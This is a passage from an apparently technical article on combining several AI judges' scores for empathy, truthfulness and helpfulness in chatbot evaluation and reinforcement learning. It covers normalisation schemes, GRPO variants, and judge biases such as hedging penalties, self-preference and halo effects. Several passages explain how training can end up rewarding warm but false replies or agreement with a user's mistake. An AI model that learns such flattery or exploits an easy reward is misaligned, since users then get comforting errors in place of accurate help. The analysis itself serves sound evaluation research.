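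The first formula correctly converts scores from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, but its ranking may still be wrong. The right ranking depends on how much truthfulness the developer would give up for one point of empathy, and neither formula was chosen to reflect that trade-off.

### Z-scores, ranges and ranks

Developers often try to avoid the problem by rescaling each judge's scores against a pool of replies or systems. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a score is from the pool's average. Min-max scaling converts the scores to a range from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example with reward models. Ranking keeps only the order of the scores.

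With P and Q alone, all three methods give a tie, because each system leads on one value. Adding a third system, R, breaks the tie, and R's scores determine whether P or Q wins. The table shows the sum of the two rescaled scores for P and for Q, with 3 as the best rank.

| Method | If R has empathy 2, truthfulness 0.80 | If R has empathy 3.5, truthfulness 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-scores | P 0.04, **Q 1.26** | **P 1.35**, Q −0.07 |
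| Min-max | P 1.00, **Q 1.50** | **P 1.58**, Q 1.00 |
| Ranks | P 4, **Q 5** | **P 5**, Q 4 |

If R is cold, it widens the range of empathy scores, so P's lead on empathy counts for less. If R is untruthful, Q's lead on truthfulness counts for less for the same reason. A developer could therefore reverse the order of P and Q by adding R to a leaderboard, even though R never comes first. Computing the averages and ranges once, on a fixed set of replies, prevents such reversals, though the choice of that set still affects the ranking.

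Z-scores give one standard deviation of empathy the same weight as one standard deviation of truthfulness. This fails badly when a judge's scores barely vary. Suppose four replies get 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 for empathy, and 0, 0, 0 and 1 for truthfulness. Both sets become the same z-scores, −0.58 three times and 1.73 once. A difference of one hundredth in empathy, which may be pure noise, counts as much as the difference between a false answer and a true one.

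Converting yes-or-no scores to z-scores gives a rare correct reply an extreme value. If only one of 16 replies is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that binary, tied or skewed scores can concentrate most of the training signal on a single reply in this way.

Computing z-scores can also erase a developer's priorities, so weights have to be applied afterwards. Multiplying every score from a judge by 0.3 shrinks the average and standard deviation by the same factor, which leaves the z-scores unchanged. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained models on medical questions whose grading criteria carried weights such as 1.0 for "essential" and 0.3 for "optional". In their main runs, they applied the weights before computing z-scores, and they acknowledge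 that this cancelled out the weights.

Min-max scaling assumes that the best reply in the pool on one value is as good as the best reply on any other, and that the worst replies are equally bad. One extreme score, like the 10 in the reward-model example, can also push all the others close together.

Ranks are safer when scores come on strange scales, because any conversion that keeps the order leaves the ranks unchanged. But they ignore distance, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.50 if no other reply lies in between. The choice between ranks and min-max scaling may not always matter much. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used a smoothed form of ranking in the step that picks which mix of values to train on next, to stop numerically large rewards from dominating it. Replacing it with min-max scaling changed their results little. They still trained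 the model itself on the raw weighted sum.

### The minimum and the pass mark

However the scores are scaled, adding them lets a high score on one value offset a low score on another, so a chatbot can make up for a false claim with enough warmth. Two other ways of combining the scores limit this.

One is to give each reply the lowest of its scores. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, describe this as one end of a family of averages:

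M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

M is the power mean of the two scores, a and b, with exponent p. When p = 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lower score counts for more, and M approaches the minimum. A reply that scores 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.60, which ranks it above a reply that scores 0.55 on both. With p near 0, the uneven reply gets about 0.52 and ranks below the even one. Under the minimum, it gets 0.30.

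Tu and colleagues combined the scores by taking the minimum in emotional-support conversations. For each turn, a chatbot wrote eight candidate replies, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored each for practical help and for emotional quality. The chatbot then trained to prefer the candidate with the highest minimum to the one with the lowest. This training raised the average minimum from 0.37 to 0.64 and reduced the average gap between the two scores from 0.26 to 0.16, measured on 406 turns from conversations held back from training.

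The same Llama model chose the training pairs and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. Tu and colleagues also did not train a version that picked candidates by the sum of the two scores. Their result therefore shows that the method improves scores from its own judge, but not that picking by the minimum works better than picking by the sum. In full ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, the lower of the trained chatbot's two scores averaged 0.29, well above the 0.15 of its starting point but slightly below the 0.32 of the original base model.

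Taking the minimum of the scores is more sensitive to differences between the judges' scales than adding them. A uniformly harsh judge doesn't change how responses rank by their sum, but it may decide every case under the minimum. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one reward is always lower than the rest, training will depend largely on that reward and ignore the others. An empathy judge that never scores above 0.5 would have this effect when paired with a truthfulness judge that never scores below 0.6.

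Noise is another weakness, because a judge that scores at random will often produce the lowest score by chance. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping half of the verdicts on one criterion, chosen at random, which made them worthless. Under a strict minimum, that criterion got 2.1 times its equal share of influence. Montero and colleagues prefer a soft minimum:

−(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−kz))

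Each z is a reply's z-score on one criterion, and k controls how much the lowest z-score counts. For z-scores of 2 and −1, the plain average is 0.5. The soft minimum is −0.36 with k = 1 and −0.65 with k = 2, and it approaches −1 as k grows. With the chosen settings, the worthless criterion got only 1.2 times its equal share. The random verdicts had no detectable effect on the trained models' final test scores under any of the methods, so the danger may be smaller than the shares suggest.

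The other method is to set a separate pass mark for each value. It needs no exchange rate between empathy and truthfulness, and it is easy to explain. If the pass marks are 3 for empathy and 0.80 for truthfulness, Q passes and P fails, however warm P is. But a reply that scores 0.79 for truthfulness fails while one that scores 0.80 passes, and a judge's severity can decide most of the outcomes, as it did with the essays. Errors also build up across judges. If each of three judges wrongly fails 10% of good replies, and their mistakes are independent, about 27% of good replies will fail at least one test. Pass marks also do not rank the replies that pass, so a developer who needs a single winner still has to combine their scores.

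### A published composite

Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, present a method for steering a language model towards three values at once, and summarise the results in one number:

average = (win rate + truthful-informative score − safety score)/3

The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that GPT-4o judges the model to have won. GPT-4o also labels which replies are truthful and which are informative, and the truthful-informative score is the proportion of truthful replies multiplied by the proportion of informative ones. The safety score is the percentage of replies that the classifier Beaver-Dam-7B flags as unsafe, so lower is better.

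The combined score runs from −33.3 to 66.7, though it looks like a percentage. Llama 2 7B scored −3.4 before steering and 56.5 afterwards, a gain of 59.9 points.

| Measure for Llama 2 7B | Before | After | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 12.5 | 98.0 | 28.5 |
| Truthful-informative score | 19.3 | 98.9 | 26.5 |
| Safety score (lower is better) | 42.0 | 27.3 | 4.9 |

Safety accounts for only 8% of the gain, and more than a quarter of the steered model's replies were still unsafe. The average score can even be higher for the less safe of two models. When Kashyap and colleagues steered Llama for helpfulness alone, 30.0% of its replies were unsafe and its average was 37.0. When they steered it for harmlessness alone, 5.3% were unsafe, but its average was 25.8, mainly because its truthful-informative score was much lower.

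The 56.5 also averages measures taken from different replies, because the steered model writes a separate reply for each value. When one reply had to serve all three values, the average fell to 54.6. That is below the 55.1 that the developers of TrinityX, a rival method, had reported, although the paper presents the 56.5 as an improvement on that score.

Kashyap and colleagues warn that the average is "a coarse summary" and say that, "due to differing scales and judges", they base their conclusions on the separate measures alongside it. But they use the average as their main example of the improvement in the abstract, and they leave the three separate measures out of the table comparing different versions of the method, so readers of that table can't tell whether a version lost points for being unsafe or for being unhelpful.

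### Learning the combination from ratings

A developer can collect overall ratings and fit a model that predicts them from the judges' scores, instead of choosing a formula. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025). They used 2,000 prompts and replies from the UltraFeedback dataset and ten judges, including ones for truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for.

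| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, rescaled | .353 |
| Plain average of ten judges, rescaled | .498 |
| Plain average, refitted with a straight line | .544 |
| Generalised additive model (a separate curve for each judge) | .575 |
| Small neural network | .578 |

The neural network improved on the plain average by .080, and the straight line alone provided .046 of that. A straight line only shifts and stretches the composite to match the ratings, without changing the order of the replies or the relative weights of the judges. More than half of the benefit therefore came from correcting the scale, and learning how to combine the judges added the other .034.

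The plain average was also much less stable than the learned combinations when the judges' scales changed. Sprejer and colleagues distorted the scales to imitate judges that had become harsher, more lenient or less likely to give extreme scores, and the plain average's R² fell by up to 40%.

The ratings came from a language model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, playing 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive. One character, picked at random, rated each reply. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average rating of all 14 characters, the additive model's R² rose to .695. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from disagreement between the characters. How well the method would predict real people's ratings is still unknown.

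The additive model also put harmlessness among the three least important judges, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for applications where safety matters. They measure importance as one minus a p-value, which indicates how strong the evidence is that a judge contributes anything but is a poor guide to how much it contributes. Harmlessness may have ranked low because it did not affect the simulated raters' scores, or because few of the 2,000 replies were harmful, in which case the harmlessness scores would hardly have varied. In either case, a developer who used the learned formula could get a combined score that barely changes when a reply is dangerous. Requiring a separate minimum score for safety would prevent that.

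Averaging many judges dilutes serious errors too. In this study, the truthfulness rubric ran from 0 to 4 and capped the score at 0.9 if a central claim was false. If the other nine scores stay the same, a fall from 4.0 to 0.9 lowers the ten-judge average by only 0.31 points.

### What a model in training learns

In an evaluation, a badly built composite gives a misleading table. In reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn high rewards, it changes the model. Under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the widely used method with which Li and colleagues trained a model on four averaged scores, training favours replies with a high "advantage" over the others written for the same prompt:

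advantage = (reply's total reward − group's average)/group's standard deviation

Li and colleagues argue that this normalisation reduces the impact of scale. It does so for the total score, but dividing the total by one number leaves the relative influence of each judge unchanged. If a truthfulness judge accounts for 87% of the variance within a group, it still does after the division.

The imbalance can also favour warmth. Suppose the empathy judge is a trained reward model whose scores have no upper limit. It gives a warm, false reply 4 points and a cooler, correct reply 1, while the truthfulness judge gives them 0 and 1. The totals are 4 and 2, so training favours the false reply.

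Several papers from 2026 address this by normalising each reward separately before adding them up. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into computer programs, explains that when rewards are normalised only after they are summed, those with high variance can dominate even if the developer meant the others to count. The method it describes comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia. The method computes a z-score for each reward within each group of replies, adds the z-scores and then normalises the total across the whole batch.

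Liu and colleagues tested the method on a task that requires a model to call software tools. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for the right output format was either 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Rewards added, then normalised (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
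| Rewards added, average subtracted, no division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Rewards normalised separately, then added (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Separate normalisation improved only modestly on ordinary GRPO, and with a 3B model the gain in correct format shrank to 0.6 percentage points. The 0% result is more striking. Leaving out the division changes the balance between groups, though not within them. When four replies differ only in format, division brings their small differences up to the same scale as those in other groups. Without it, groups with large differences in correctness probably outweighed them.

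Adding rewards before normalising them also loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that replies with the same total get the same advantage, however they earned it. A warm, false reply and a cold, true one can therefore get the same advantage. Normalising each reward separately often gives such replies different advantages, but not always. Liu and colleagues give the example of three replies that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on another, and they state that their method would produce non-zero advantages. Each reward's z-scores are non-zero, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every reply.

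Montero and colleagues' results are less favourable to separate normalisation. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini marked 5 to 17 criteria per question as met or unmet. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with scoring rubrics. The table shows the best score during training, averaged over five runs.

| How the rewards were combined | 3B | 7B | 14B |
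|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.242 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| Average of separate z-scores | 0.178 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Strict minimum of z-scores | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.243 |
| Soft minimum of z-scores | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.254 |

Averaging separate z-scores was no better than the plain weighted sum at any model size, and at 14B it did worse than asking the judge for one overall score. This is probably because one judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on all the criteria, which left little scale mismatch to repair, and because the z-scores cancelled the priority weights that the plain sum kept. In a single run at 7B, applying the weights after the z-scores raised the best result from 0.198 to 0.213. The soft minimum came first or tied for first in the table, but its lead over the weighted sum was negligible at the two smaller sizes.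 Its advantage in stability was clearer, since by the end of training the 14B model's score had dropped to 0.217 with the soft minimum and to about 0.04 with the weighted sum or the averaged z-scores.

Even after separate normalisation, rewards can have unequal influence. If a judge gives every reply in a group the same score, it contributes nothing to training on that prompt. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, a reward's total influence is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. If empathy scores vary in every group but truthfulness scores vary in only 20% of groups, empathy has five times the influence of truthfulness. A truthfulness judge that dominated the raw sum could therefore have less influence than the empathy judge once each reward is normalised.

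Normalising within small groups also magnifies trivial differences, as in the example of 0.70 and 0.71. *DVAO* (2026) counters this by giving more weight to rewards that vary more within the group. This suppresses noise but assumes that a small spread means there is little to learn. If an empathy judge uses only a narrow part of its scale, the adjustment brings back part of the original imbalance. Correlation between rewards also shrinks the training signal, because when two rewards rise together, their total varies more and GRPO divides by a larger number. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that a reward on a large scale can dominate this divisor, and corrects the divisor without altering the balance between the rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects to adding normalised rewards at all, arguing that this still weights them implicitly and that conflicting values still interfere with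 each other.

Weights may also fail because some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under a length limit. The model first learned to be brief. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often its answers ran over the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Empathy could be the easy reward in a chatbot, since adding a sympathetic sentence takes less skill than getting the facts right.

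Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. Combined with separate normalisation, this rule raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could likewise reward warmth only in replies that the truthfulness judge accepts. The sympathetic reply about antibiotics and flu would then get no reward for its sympathy. But whenever the truthfulness judge wrongly rejected a reply, the model would also lose the reward for warmth.

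## What biases does each judge bring?

Many of a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, it may reject answers that sound unsure or favour replies from its own model family. This kind of bias, unlike severity, raises the scores of some replies relative to others of the same quality, so it can change how they rank.

### Truthfulness: knowledge and reference answers

Without reference material, a truthfulness judge can catch only errors that conflict with what its model learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it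 flagged the reply.

Kumar and colleagues tested judges with and without the source document, using claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by it. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims it flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, so using a better model did not make up for a missing document. The gap may be smaller for common knowledge, such as whether antibiotics work on flu, because a judge can check that from memory.

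A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. On news summaries, giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of that gain. A story has many acceptable summaries, and the judge probably treated some harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

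A correct answer can be worded in several ways. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, reports that during development many models gave valid synonyms missing from the answer list. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the AI judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were correct but less specific than the official one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a general pattern in which judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges with only a reference are limited by what it leaves out.

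A judge with a marking guide can still be too generous. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists. It got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, or about 0.47 per answer, and its scores averaged 0.46 points too high, so nearly all of its mistakes were giving credit for items the answer didn't meet.

A judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 judges to mark replies by the reference provided. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would get by marking everything "incorrect". GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. In the worst failures, judges rejected replies that matched the false reference.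 Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the task.

Overruling a false reference is sometimes useful, because answer keys contain errors. But a judge that does this could also reject a correct answer about something that changed after its training, such as who holds a public office. GPT-5's small drop suggests that this risk is lower with newer judges.

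### Hedged but correct answers

A truthfulness judge may penalise a chatbot for admitting doubt, even when a truthful chatbot should. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing the facts. Five judges marked the answers as correct or incorrect using reference answers. The table shows the judges' accuracy on answers written by GPT-4.

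| Judge (accuracy in %) | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell 19 points on correct answers and rose 6.5 points on wrong ones when the answers were hedged, because hedging made it more likely to mark an answer incorrect whether or not it was right. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to mark hedged answers correct. People who marked a sample of the same material were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, so they practically ignored the hedges.

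All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. If the bias persists, a chatbot trained on such a judge's verdicts will learn to sound certain. If the pipeline also includes an honesty judge like UltraFeedback's, which rewards expressed doubt that matches the answer's accuracy, the two judges would push the chatbot in opposite directions.

### Helpfulness: length, formatting and agreement

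Judges often give longer replies higher scores, but longer replies may also be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained people and the same nine models then scored each of the 5,364 replies on criteria such as helpfulness, completeness and correctness. The AI judges gave longer replies higher scores on every criterion, but this link practically disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human scores, which suggests that the judges favoured long replies about as much as people did.

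That result doesn't rule out a bias toward length. If people overrate long replies, a judge that matches their ratings will too, and comparing its scores with human scores can't reveal the bias.

Formatting is harder to separate from quality, because the rubric may include it as a criterion. The helpfulness prompt that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used lists style, format and "appropriate chat formatting" among the things to consider, so a judge that gives a neat list extra credit is following instructions. The judge is biased if it gives more credit than people would, or if it overlooks missing content because of the layout. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did not measure formatting separately, and they name style as a factor that may still affect their results.

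A reply can also score higher on helpfulness by agreeing with the user, for a similar reason. The same prompt includes the user's implicit expectations in the criteria, and the man who feels guilty about the antibiotics may expect the chatbot to agree with him. If the judge has no correct answer to check against, it could reward the reply for endorsing his mistake.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in statistical analysis, guards against this by showing the judge the correct interpretation of the data. The judge then checks whether the chatbot's account is more positive than the data support. This design measures how sycophantic the chatbot is, but not how many points an ordinary helpfulness judge would award for sycophancy. It is easier to explain how biases toward formatting and agreement could arise than to say how large they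 are.

Human helpfulness ratings are also biased, which matters when developers use them to check a judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models after seeing a web page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. People who thought they had a stronger model started with higher opinions of it. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the quality of their work depended only on the model they actually had.

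Those ratings were of whole models, and the effect may be smaller for single replies. Developers should still hide the model's name from human raters, because otherwise a fair judge could look too harsh on a famous chatbot and too generous to an unknown one.

### Empathy: warm phrases and patient groups

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each write 156 short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. The prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education, region and illness. Both models then scored all 312 speeches from 1 to 3 for affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding them). Cognitive empathy scores were high almost everywhere, so the results below concern affective empathy.

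The rubric gives the top score to a speech that shares and validates the patient's emotions and conveys warmth. Yao and colleagues illustrate affective empathy with the sentence "I feel sad for you and am here with you". A chatbot could say this to any patient, so a judge that looks for such sentences would reward a stock phrase as much as a reply specific to the patient. Longer speeches have room for more of these phrases. The study did not vary length or wording independently, so we can't tell from it how many points either one adds.

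The scores provide evidence of bias by patient group. GPT-4o scored Claude's speeches 0.26 points higher when the patient was a child or an older adult than when the patient was middle-aged. Claude's own scores for the same speeches differed by only 0.03 points, so the age pattern must depend on the judge. Either GPT-4o overrated the speeches to young and old patients, or Claude missed a real difference in warmth.

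The two judges agreed more closely about education. Both scored Claude's speeches to patients with a high-school education about half a point higher than its speeches to patients with a medical degree. The simplest explanation is that Claude wrote more warmly to the first group. But both judges saw the description of the patient, so they may have shared a stereotype about who needs comfort. A cleaner test would keep the speech the same and change only the description.

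Yao and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that the AI judges missed a regional difference that human raters noticed. The human raters gave lower scores to speeches for African women than to speeches for European women (p = 0.029), while neither AI judge showed a statistically significant difference. But Claude's scores leaned the same way (p = 0.075), and a significant result for one rater and a nonsignificant result for another do not show that the two raters differ. Each group also had only ten speeches.

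### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own replies higher than equally good replies from other models. A judge that scores its own replies above other models' replies does not necessarily have this bias, because its replies may be better. Scoring them above the human ratings is not reliable evidence of the bias either, because the judge may be lenient with every model.

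Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate these explanations with a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score:

judge's score = baseline + judge's leniency + b × human score + own-reply bonus + same-family bonus + adjustment for the criterion + error

The human score stands in for quality, and b measures how closely the judge follows it. The own-reply bonus applies only when the judge wrote the reply, and the same-family bonus only when a related model did. One of the paper's illustrations sets the baseline and leniency to zero, b to 0.8 and the own-reply bonus to 0.25. If people score two replies 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's reply 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own reply 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The difference of 0.25 is self-preference, because the human scores are equal.

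The method showed that, in the real scores collected in November 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own replies roughly 0.02 too high. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could decide which of two good models came first. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B rated its own replies too low, especially for faithfulness to the source text.

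The bonus varied by criterion. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was larger for correctness than for most other qualities. A developer who uses one of these models as both chatbot and judge may therefore inflate the truthfulness score more than the helpfulness score. The study did not include empathy.

If a judge's own replies really are better and noisy human scores capture only part of the difference, the regression will count the rest as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from other AI models in place of the human ones and got similar results, which makes human error a less likely explanation. The regression also can't distinguish a judge that favours its own replies from one that favours a style its replies happen to use.

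*The Biased Oracle* offers a test of self-preference for empathy, since each model scored its own speeches and the other's.

| Judge | GPT-4o's speeches | Claude's speeches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.35 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.34 | 2.08 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o and Claude, acting as judges, both preferred GPT-4o's speeches, which may simply have been warmer. Yao and colleagues instead conclude that GPT-4o inflated its own scores and Claude deflated its own. Suppose GPT-4o's speeches were better by q, and each judge added a bonus to its own work. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4o scored its own speeches 0.33 points higher than Claude's, which would be q plus GPT-4o's bonus. Claude scored GPT-4o's speeches 0.26 points higher than its own, which would be q minus Claude's bonus. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves about 0.08 points for the two bonuses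 together, or an average of 0.04 each. Each judge's overall leniency cancels out because each difference compares scores from the same judge.

Four members of the research team scored 40 of GPT-4o's speeches, and in every patient group GPT-4o scored those speeches higher than they did. That could be self-preference, but GPT-4o also gave Claude's speeches 0.26 points more than Claude did, so it may just be lenient. Telling the two explanations apart would require human ratings of Claude's speeches, which the team did not collect.

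### Halo between values

A warm tone might raise the truthfulness judge's score even when the facts stay the same, and a factual error might lower the empathy judge's score. A correlation between the two judges' scores wouldn't prove that either judge is biased, because warmth can be linked to real changes in accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* found that the effect of warmth varies with the task, the model and the way developers make the model warmer.

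A direct test would need four versions of one reply: warm and correct, warm and false, cool and correct, and cool and false. If a truthfulness judge scores the warm false version above the cool false one, tone has affected its score. If an empathy judge scores the warm false version below the warm correct one, the error has affected its score. Few published studies appear to have tested warmth this way. The closest is the hedging experiment, which changed how confident an answer sounded but not its facts. It shows that tone can change a verdict on correctness, at least with older judges, though a friendly tone may not have the same effect as an unsure one.

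The second kind of leak is also harder to define. An empathy judge might mark down the flu reply because false medical advice seems uncaring. That counts as halo only if the developer's definition of empathy doesn't include giving sound advice.

The best measurements of halo come from the essay audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which judges scored Brazilian essays on five criteria. A strong writer tends to do well on all five, so some correlation between them is legitimate. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion, then measured how strongly the remaining scores correlated across criteria. This correlation, called residual halo, averaged .26 across the 12 judges and ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Nova 2 Lite.

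An initial comparison, in which the judges and trained human raters scored different essays on different criteria, suggested that the judges showed more halo. The human raters' halo figures on two sets of English essays ranged from .00 to .26. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed the judges and human raters together.

| English essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
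|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set, so the comparison gives no credible evidence that AI judges are worse than trained people, though it doesn't establish that they are better. The human raters' figures rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59 just because the second analysis included the judges, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and calls the question unresolved.

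Asking for one criterion at a time reduced halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call instead of all five in one, their median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six. This test was exploratory, and five calls cost more than one. A pipeline with a separate call for each value already has this protection. But one quality of a reply can still influence the score for another, because the empathy judge still reads a false claim and the truthfulness judge still reads a sympathetic opening.

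### One model or several

If one GPT model judges all three values, it may score a GPT chatbot too highly on each of them. The size of this bias may differ between values, because self-preference varied by criterion in *Play Favorites*.

When a different model judges each value, a judge's bias toward its own model family raises a chatbot's score on one value rather than on all of them. Suppose a GPT model judges empathy and a Claude model judges truthfulness, and each adds 0.02 to the scores of its own family. If a GPT chatbot and a Claude chatbot were equally empathetic and truthful, the GPT chatbot would score higher on empathy and the Claude chatbot higher on truthfulness. A reader could easily mistake this for a trade-off between the two values. Choosing judges from families that none of the tested chatbots belong to would avoid this error.

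Another option is to have several models judge every value. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash on each short answer, so one model's preference for its own family can't decide the result alone. A vote doesn't help when the judges make the same mistake, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that different models often do. For example, if the answer key omits a valid synonym, all three judges may mark that synonym wrong.

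## Does a model's empathy score measure empathy?

When three judges reject a valid synonym, anyone with a dictionary can show they are wrong. Empathy has no such reference, so developers need other ways to check whether an empathy score measures empathy. They also need to decide what the score should measure, because "empathy" covers several things and a judge can observe only some of them.

### What a judge can observe

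Yao and colleagues had their judges score cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's feelings, and affective empathy, which is sharing them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, add concern for the person and a wish to reduce their suffering. All of these are internal to whoever is empathising. Wenger and colleagues argue that an AI system has no emotional experience and so can't share a feeling or truly want to help. A judge can't tell from a reply whether this is true, because someone who feels nothing can write the same sentence as someone who is deeply moved.

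A judge can assess expressed empathy, the empathy shown in the words. This may differ from the empathy the recipient perceives, as Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They measured expressed empathy because collecting ratings from people seeking mental health support is difficult and ethically risky.

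Whether the recipient feels understood is a separate matter, and a judge can only predict it. In the flu example, the judge can check whether the reply responds to the man's guilt, but not whether he felt better after reading it.

Even recognising what a person feels is harder from text alone. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared Gemini 3.5 Flash's emotion ratings for 450 utterances with those of human raters. The intraclass correlation was .80 for disgust, which people tend to express in distinctive words, and .66 for depression. The paper attributes the weaker results partly to the lack of vocal tone and facial expression.

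### EPITOME's three components

EPITOME, a framework by Sharma and colleagues, divides expressed empathy into three components and scores each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The examples in the table are replies to someone who wrote, "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Component | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
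| Interpretations | Shows an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Under EPITOME, the chatbot's reply in the flu example would probably get 1 for emotional reactions, because it sounds caring but doesn't state a feeling of its own. It would get 2 for interpretations, because it calls the man's experience heartbreaking, and 0 for explorations, because it contains no questions.

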